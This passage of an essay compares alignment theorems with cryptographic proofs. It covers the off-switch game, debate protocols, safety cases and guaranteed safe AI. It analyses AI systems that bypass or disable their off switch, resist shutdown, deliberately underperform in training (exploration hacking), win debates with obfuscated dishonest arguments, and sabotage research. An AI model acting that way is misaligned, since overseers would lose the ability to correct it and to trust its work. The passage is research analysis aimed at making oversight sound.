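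An attack with a worse asymptotic running time can still do more harm. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack still takes exponential time, but it cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Anthropic recovered two such keys. For HAWK-512 the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical.

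### What the review group recommended

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It advised users to choose the highest security level their applications can support and to design systems that can switch schemes quickly. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and urged NIST to standardize a wider variety of schemes even if they are less efficient. Ryan, however, told people already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes.

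Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise, and CIRG judged that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the lattices' theoretical foundation. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that mainstream schemes without the extra structure are secure.

A failed attack is better evidence of hardness when more effort went into it. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks, what they tried and how much effort they spent on each. I think this is its most important recommendation, because a hardness assumption that survives a serious, documented attempt by the best models has better support than one that only people have attacked.

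 Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues similarly that confidence should come from withstanding scrutiny and not from an absence of attacks. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

### The weaknesses that nobody has described

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they disclosed on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately and reported them to the US government, which referred to them in a 2 December announcement urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

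The companies did not say which systems are affected, how much easier an attack becomes, whether it needs a quantum computer or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much computation is required at the sizes people use, as Szeider did for ETH and CIRG did for lattices.

Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. The move is expensive and disruptive, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The schedule doesn't show how close anyone is to a practical attack, since a large organization needs to start long before the danger arrives.

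The disclosures may also weaken hybrid key exchange. Many secure connections now combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method so that they stay private if either one is secure. If the older method turns out to be among the affected systems, those connections will depend on ML-KEM alone, and therefore on the hardness of structured lattice problems.

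## The off-switch game: a small theorem that depends on a rational human

Alignment theorems often rest on assumptions about people, which are harder to state precisely than the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. One of the simplest such theorems concerns whether an AI system would let a person switch it off.

A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a system with a fixed goal corrigible, but the best they could get was a system that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

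### Why waiting is worth at least as much as acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach, in which the robot's goal is to benefit the human but it is unsure what the human wants. Let U be the value to the human of some action the robot could take. The human knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

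- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the human always chooses correctly, allowing the action when U is positive and switching the robot off when U is negative. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as both alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

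For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The robot gains 0.5 by leaving its switch alone, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

This is a version of the standard decision-theory result that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive.

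### How much human error the robot will tolerate

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 9(1 − e) − 0.5e = 9 − 9.5e. When e is more than about 5.3%, this is less than 8.5, and the robot calculates that it would do better to bypass the switch.

An overcautious overseer is a bigger threat to the robot's deference than a careless one. If the human blocks a fraction c of bad actions and a fraction v of good ones, the robot's gain from waiting is 0.5c − 9v. A human who approves everything leaves the robot indifferent, while one who blocks every bad action and more than one in 18 good ones gives it a reason to disable the switch.

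The robot also tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. If the chance of the bad outcome is one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the robot stops deferring once the human errs more than about 0.05% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this problem. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also analysed a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

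σ² × (the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. Waiting can benefit the robot only if, on average, the human is more likely to approve better actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

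Asking the human must also lose little utility. In the original example, the robot would stop asking if getting an answer reduced utility by more than 0.5. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if getting human feedback doesn't reduce utility at all.

### A robot with a sign error

The theorem also assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they aren't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

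In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and only the human knows which case holds. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to count the −50 as +54.

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it assigns the action a value of at least 2 in either case. The error and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

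If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But the value becomes negative again if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the button works.

Carey tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the robot's rewards. When the reward for shutting down was large, the robot shut down even when it was working properly. When the reward only offset the robot's expected loss from shutting down, the result depended on whether avoiding the button brought a tiny loss or a tiny gain.

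The faulty robot in these examples violates the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem still holds. But the examples show that it is a poor substitute for an off switch. People want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, and one of the most likely failures is a mistake in the robot's model of human preferences. Carey therefore recommended a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

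### A perfectly rational human who knows less than the robot

A robot with correct beliefs and a perfectly rational human may still have reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side private information. In one of their games, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

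| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can judge only by the version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human approves. The overall expected value is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This raises the expected value to 1.75, the most the two can achieve without talking to each other. The assistant then bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has exactly the same goal as the human.

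An obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the human which code it has. The human could then approve only the two good combinations, for an expected value of 2, and the assistant could wait every time. Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is optimal whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But they also constructed games with more limited communication in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Giving the human more information can also make the assistant wait less.

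Bypassing the switch benefits the human in these games because both players have the same goal. But the human can't distinguish an assistant that acts alone because it knows more from one that acts alone because of a sign error. Advanced systems are likely to know many things their overseers don't, so this problem could come up often.

### What defenders take from the theorem

Russell, who worked on both the 2016 and the 2024 papers, has long advocated "provably beneficial" AI. Such a machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Researchers call the formal models of this approach assistance games, and the off-switch game is one of the simplest.

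On this view, the theorem is valuable mainly because it shows designers that they should preserve a robot's uncertainty about human preferences. A robot that is certain of its objective will defer only to a perfect human, and no human is perfect, so deference requires this uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, and warns against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. Defenders can also point out that a robot shouldn't always defer, as the toddler example shows. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether such conditional deference is a feature or a bug.

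This is sensible design advice, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer. Its incentive to wait disappears as it learns what people want. A designer can't simply keep it ignorant, because a robot with too much uncertainty is ineffective, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found. They also warned that if the robot has another source of information about human preferences, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on the information architecture as well as on calibration.

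Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds two philosophical doubts. An AI agent might not value learning, because the result about free information applies to agents that maximize expected value, and some other decision rules allow an agent to prefer ignorance. Even an agent that does value learning might not learn our actual preferences.

### Rewarding the agent for waiting

Designers could instead reward deference directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five goals in order of priority:

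1. Wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that change what other goals could be achieved.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on these goals, with weights chosen so that the safety goals outweigh the task. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the penalty for side effects is all-or-nothing, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Waiting scores +1 on the first goal and acting scores −1, a difference of 86 points after weighting. The other goals can reduce this advantage by at most 85, so the agent always waits.

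This result doesn't require a rational human or an uncertain robot. In the earlier example, the agent would wait even for a human who got every decision wrong, although acting is worth 8.5 to that human and waiting is worth −0.5. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, or the reverse.

To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi also assumes vigilance, meaning that the human switches the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, given what the human knows. This is weaker than assuming the human knows U, but it still requires good judgement. If shutdown is also harmless on average, the theorem guarantees that the human doesn't lose on average, but not that waiting is better than acting.

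A real system would have to learn these goals, and would do so imperfectly. According to the paper's abstract, the results still hold if the agent learns each goal with a small mean-squared error. But the theorems assume a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, which a small average error doesn't guarantee. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours ranked goals for the shutdown problem, but finds that learning them from people's choices is problematic even when those people are fully rational.

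The version for many rounds has bounds too weak to be useful. Its proof requires each safety margin to exceed the most the agent could gain or lose in later rounds. That amount depends on the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. The requirement can be met only if γ is less than 1/9, because the third margin is always less than the fourth weight, α₄, and the proof allows later gains or losses of more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). The limit given in the appendix, 1/3 at best, is too high. An agent with γ below 1/9 would give a reward two rounds away less than 1/81 of its full weight, so it would hardly plan ahead. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work out a proof.

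The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 1/20 and ten rounds, it multiplies the combined error by more than 500 billion. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still, because it requires the worst expected task value in any safe situation to at least equal the maximum possible value. Even when the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

The single-round theorem doesn't have these problems, and it shows clearly how a designer can make deference independent of the human's competence. In the 2025 paper, Nayebi called the framework the first "implementable" one for corrigibility. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi calls it the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, but says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

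### Is a rational human a better idealization than a random oracle?

The off-switch theorem assumes that a person judges perfectly, much as a proof in the random oracle model assumes that a hash function is perfectly random. Neither exists, but the effect of a small departure from the ideal is easier to calculate in the off-switch game. If the human errs 3% of the time, waiting in the original example is still worth about 8.7, so the robot still defers. Cryptographers have no comparable figure for how far SHA-256 is from a random oracle, or for how much a given departure would matter.

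However, hash functions are much easier to study than human judgement. SHA-256 is the same everywhere, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure for everyone who uses it. Human judgement varies with the person, the task, the time of day and how the robot describes its proposal. The attack on the GKR proof system worked because a program could compute the hash that was supposed to test it. A robot that can predict its overseer's reactions could similarly search for the description most likely to win approval. The robot in the theorem has no reason to mislead the human, because they share the same goal, but a robot with a faulty goal might have one.

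Cryptographers can test the random oracle idealization by looking for patterns in the hash function and checking whether a protocol lets attackers use the function's code. To test the assumption of a rational human, researchers could give overseers a mixture of proposals already known to be good or bad, and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. They could repeat the test with a system trained to get bad proposals approved. In the original example, about 57 representative decisions without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5.3%. Showing a low enough error rate for the more confident robot would take about 6,000. Such tests require knowing the right answers, which is hardest for the advanced work where oversight matters most.

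The robot also needs testing, because the off-switch theorem covers only a robot that maximizes expected human benefit using accurate probabilities. A random oracle proof, by contrast, covers any attacker that treats the hash function as a black box. Researchers could check whether actions that a system rates as 90% likely to be good turn out well about 90% of the time. They could also vary the system's uncertainty and the overseer's reliability, since the theorem implies that the system should defer more when it is less certain and less when the overseer makes more mistakes. If the system defers equally often in every condition, it may have learned deference as a habit during training, and the theorem would give no reason to expect that habit to last.

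## Debate: a theorem revised as its assumptions failed

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems to be honest in work that is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems argue about a question, a weaker judge (usually a person) picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever most damages the other's answer. After training, people can ask a system for its answer without holding a debate.

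The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues acknowledged that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In their small experiment, a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two debating programs chose the pixels.

### What perfect debaters could settle

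They also proved that a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. A judge that only checks proposed answers can settle questions in NP, which probably leaves out many PSPACE problems, such as working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

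The proof is short because mathematicians already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as the question of whether the first player in a game can win however the second player replies. Alice and Bob play that game, and the judge checks the result.

A debate can reduce a huge question to one that a judge can easily check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are below 50. If she correctly answers 15, she is committed to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that range too. Because her counts must add up to a false total, every split leaves her with a false claim about a shorter range. After about seven splits, she is claiming that a single number, say 91, is prime, and the judge only has to check that 91 = 7 × 13. The same method would settle a claim about the number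 of primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in about 1,000 splits.

The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and no known method could count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in any realistic time.
- They play optimally, so training has to find the best strategies or something close to them.
- The judge is reliable. In the theorem, the judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and it never makes a mistake.

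Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to meet these conditions, and described their complexity results as "analogies only."

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Experiments with people soon showed how much depended on unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which one person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a separate copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

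The researchers had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument from plausible steps, a few of which are false, without knowing which ones. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false steps either, so the dishonest debater can tell the judge that the opponent would have pointed out any flaw.

Factoring provides a simple example. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a number published as a factoring challenge, is not prime. A dishonest debater says it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those two claims is false, but an honest debater who could identify a false one for any X could also factor the number. If factoring is as hard as RSA encryption assumes, that difficulty would help the dishonest debater win.

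Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool a judge in practice, because the two sides' arguments look so different. But they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. In these versions, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way.

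A long honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to a judge. The researchers wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had about 30 steps in each. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a basic claim to favour the honest side. Checking steps at random doesn't solve this, because if one step in 10,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 of them will find it only 1% of the time.

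Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with debaters of limited power, people could trust a debate's conclusions only on a much smaller class of questions, called MA. These are roughly the questions for which a fast randomized program can check a complete written argument. If the debaters can write out such an argument, there is much less need for a debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accepted this limit and proved what debate can do within it. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs to do about T log T work and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Obfuscation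 fails because the debater has to write out every step. To claim that RSA-2048 is prime, for example, a debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

Proof systems such as GKR also let a weak verifier check a long computation, and they need only one prover. But they require a computation that people can write down as mathematics, and nobody can write down human judgment that way. The main theorems about single provers fail when a computation consults something whose workings are hidden, but adding a competing debater avoids this problem.

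The 2023 theorems assume that a complete argument exists, that a person could judge it by reading it in full, and that the debaters can produce it. They also assume that the debaters can accurately predict human judgments.

People may disagree about a step in an argument, so the debaters report probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and 75% of people would say that a certain study has a serious flaw. An honest Alice reports 75%, and if Bob objects, the judge polls people to check whether she is about right. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore also assumes that changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, for some number K.

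The number of human judgments grows with K². K can be as large as the number of steps, and when it is, polling takes more work than reading the entire argument. The constant is also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgments to settle one objection, because the judge has to measure a probability to within one part in 600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

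### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Writing everything out gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that a short exchange could settle a question with a very long justification. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to recover this by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims.
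2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Alice gains, and Bob loses, when his later estimates or the person's judgment show that he was wrong in the direction she named.

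Bob can now reject Alice's argument without finding the flaw in it. Suppose the argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about one point, so she gains very little.

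The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward according to how often her answers are correct. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice does as well as she can against a Bob who responds optimally, her answers are correct with probability greater than 1 − 5ε.

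The new assumption is that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being reversed. For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Reversing 100 of those 400 at random removes the majority. Each favourable study had a 1/4 chance of being reversed and the conclusion was certain to change, so ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof with 600 indispensable steps, breaking one step at random makes the proof fail. Each step had only a 1/600 chance of being broken, so ρ = 600.

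If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this failure acceptable because it makes the method less useful without rewarding false answers. For mathematical claims, they suggest asking the debaters for proofs that Lean can check.

The theorem's bounds are weak at realistic sizes. For an argument with ten subclaims per claim, five levels deep, and ρ = 4, guaranteeing that 95% of answers are correct requires the argument to be stable for all but about one question in 410,000, and Alice to know her subclaims equally reliably. The bound on Bob's work is more than 10²² consultations of Alice's strategy, ignoring constant factors and the length of the question. The complete argument has only about 100,000 basic claims, so writing it out would take far less work.

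Deeper arguments don't help in this example, because each added level multiplies the bound on Bob's work by ρ² = 16 but the size of the complete argument by only 10. A better proof might reduce the bound, as Coron's did for signatures. But the present proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build Bob, because its construction needs the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that an exponential-time construction is probably unavoidable without further assumptions.

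The theorem published in 2025 was also wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the proof didn't work with that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by limiting changes in each subclaim's own probability. The corrected version is dated July 2026, about 13 months after the original. The correction came faster than those for OAEP and OCB2, although far fewer people were relying on this theorem.

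In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The corrected paper claims only to mitigate the problem.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their method uses a single prover instead. It assumes that the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong, so the verifier can check a sample. If the conclusion would hold despite errors in 1% of the judgments, one version needs on the order of 100 checks, though it works only against provers with limited computing power. The assumption about wrong judgments is similar to stability, and the proof with 600 indispensable steps fails to meet it too.

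### What a safety case needs besides a theorem

UK AISI organized much of its early alignment research around what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Like the asymptotic theorems about encryption, they may guarantee nothing at the sizes people use.

Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, described the approach as a middle ground between testing alone and full verification. Researchers prove that a system is safe at equilibrium, then look for evidence that training has reached the equilibrium. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and other former UK AISI researchers announced in 2026, aims to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and to bring real training as close to those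 assumptions as possible.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues imagined a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research for a company in an offline data centre. The agent works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, then the company resets the data centre. To argue that the agent won't sabotage the research, the developer has to defend four claims.

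1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly optimally. A theorem can show that good enough players exist within realistic computing limits, but not that training has found them. When the system stops improving, it may be deliberately avoiding its best arguments so that training won't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and consider it a major gap.

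2. A system that plays this well is nearly always correct. Here the developer compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and consults a simulated human judge about each one. A theorem should show that debate gives almost the same answers. Trial debates on questions with known answers could show whether human judges make systematic mistakes. The developer also needs evidence that the arguments are stable, and the sketch leaves that evidence box blank.

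3. The error rate stays low during use. The company continues training the system on debates about its actual work, so the developer needs evidence that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy.

4. A low error rate is safe enough. This requires a setting in which a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Experts would estimate how many bad actions effective sabotage requires, and the developer would calculate whether the agent could take that many before the reset.

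Proofs are therefore the main evidence for only two subclaims, that good players exist and that debate matches the imaginary process. Buhl and colleagues hoped prover-estimator debate would establish both. That protocol was unpublished when they wrote, and its first published theorem turned out to be wrong. Their structure would also work with another protocol, but they concluded that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques."

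### When the system can choose where it fails

Even a complete proof of this kind would usually guarantee success only with probability 1 − ε. UK AISI points out that learning theory normally treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, while the worst case for safety is an advanced system that controls where they occur. A system that answers 10,000 questions with an error rate of 0.1% gets about ten wrong. Those ten errors might be harmless if they were random, but they could be disastrous if they were all in the system's answers about whether its successor is safe. As in Goldwasser and Micali's objection to Rabin's theorem, an average over many inputs gives little protection on the inputs that matter most.

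Buhl and colleagues respond by treating every error as the worst one possible and counting how many errors a disaster would take. This is sensible, but whether a run reaches that number depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in a quadrillion. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 19 runs and takes 200 bad actions in the twentieth also has an average error rate of 1%. The developer needs a limit on errors in each run, but the prover-estimator theorem limits only the average error over questions.

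Repeated checks have the same weakness. In the sketch, the company debates the final paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently misses a flaw 10% of the time, the chance that five debates all miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if the agent has found a kind of flaw that the checker always misses, the paper passes all five debates.

### Experiments on judges and debaters

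Earlier experiments found that debate helped judges most when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and helped less or not at all when everyone had the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A weaker AI model judged whether a stronger model's answer was correct after hearing either the stronger model's defence alone or both the defence and a critic's argument.

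The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.) The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

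Letting the two sides rebut each other added no measurable benefit, so the gain came from a single critique rather than a long debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when current models debate, their accuracy decays after a few turns. The theorems depend on debates that stay accurate for many rounds, so these results are little evidence for or against the theorems.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study, takes its title from its main finding, which accounts for what judges believed beforehand. Without that adjustment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between human and AI judges matters because human time is expensive, and developers would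 probably use AI models to simulate human judges for most of the training.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some evidence that lying is harder than telling the truth. But the experiment used subjective questions, so it couldn't measure whether judges reached the right answer. A debater who sincerely holds a false belief might have the same advantage when arguing for it.

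Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, so they could not test whether rewarding the winner makes a system more honest. For now, a developer can at least test an AI critic on questions with known answers before using it, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

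## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want proofs about what happens in the world when an AI system acts, whereas a debate theorem is about whether a system's answers are correct. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They want the most dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and argue that testing alone can't provide that much assurance.

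The approach has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes an action, and a gatekeeper lets the action through only if the verifier approves.

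Whatever the verifier proves is a statement about the model. To make it apply to the world too, Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. They rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
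|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomized tests built from a template |
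| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by humans | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
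| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Search with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only at levels 8 to 10. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the simulator predicts no harm.

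### The claim that proof is the only path

A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made the stronger claim that building systems that provably meet their requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, even when finding it is very hard. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system write a program together with a proof that the program meets their requirements, and run the program only if the proof passes the check. Computer chips, drones and laboratory machines would not operate without such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro add that if no proof of safety exists,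 a hostile AI system will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it.

The title claim of "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" is partly true by definition, since the paper counts only a proof as a guarantee. Its more substantial claim is that such proofs will soon be feasible. The paper correctly predicted rapid progress in automated theorem proving, as the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP show. But a proof makes an action impossible only in the model. The KRACK attacks on Wi-Fi worked even though the handshake they exploited had been proved secure.

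Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, are more cautious. They present guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio and accept that other routes to a quantitative guarantee may exist.

### A DNA synthesis machine

Laboratories use machines that make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make a pathogen. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification requires rejecting sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to human health, and accepting beneficial ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier must show that the risk from a sequence is below a chosen limit.

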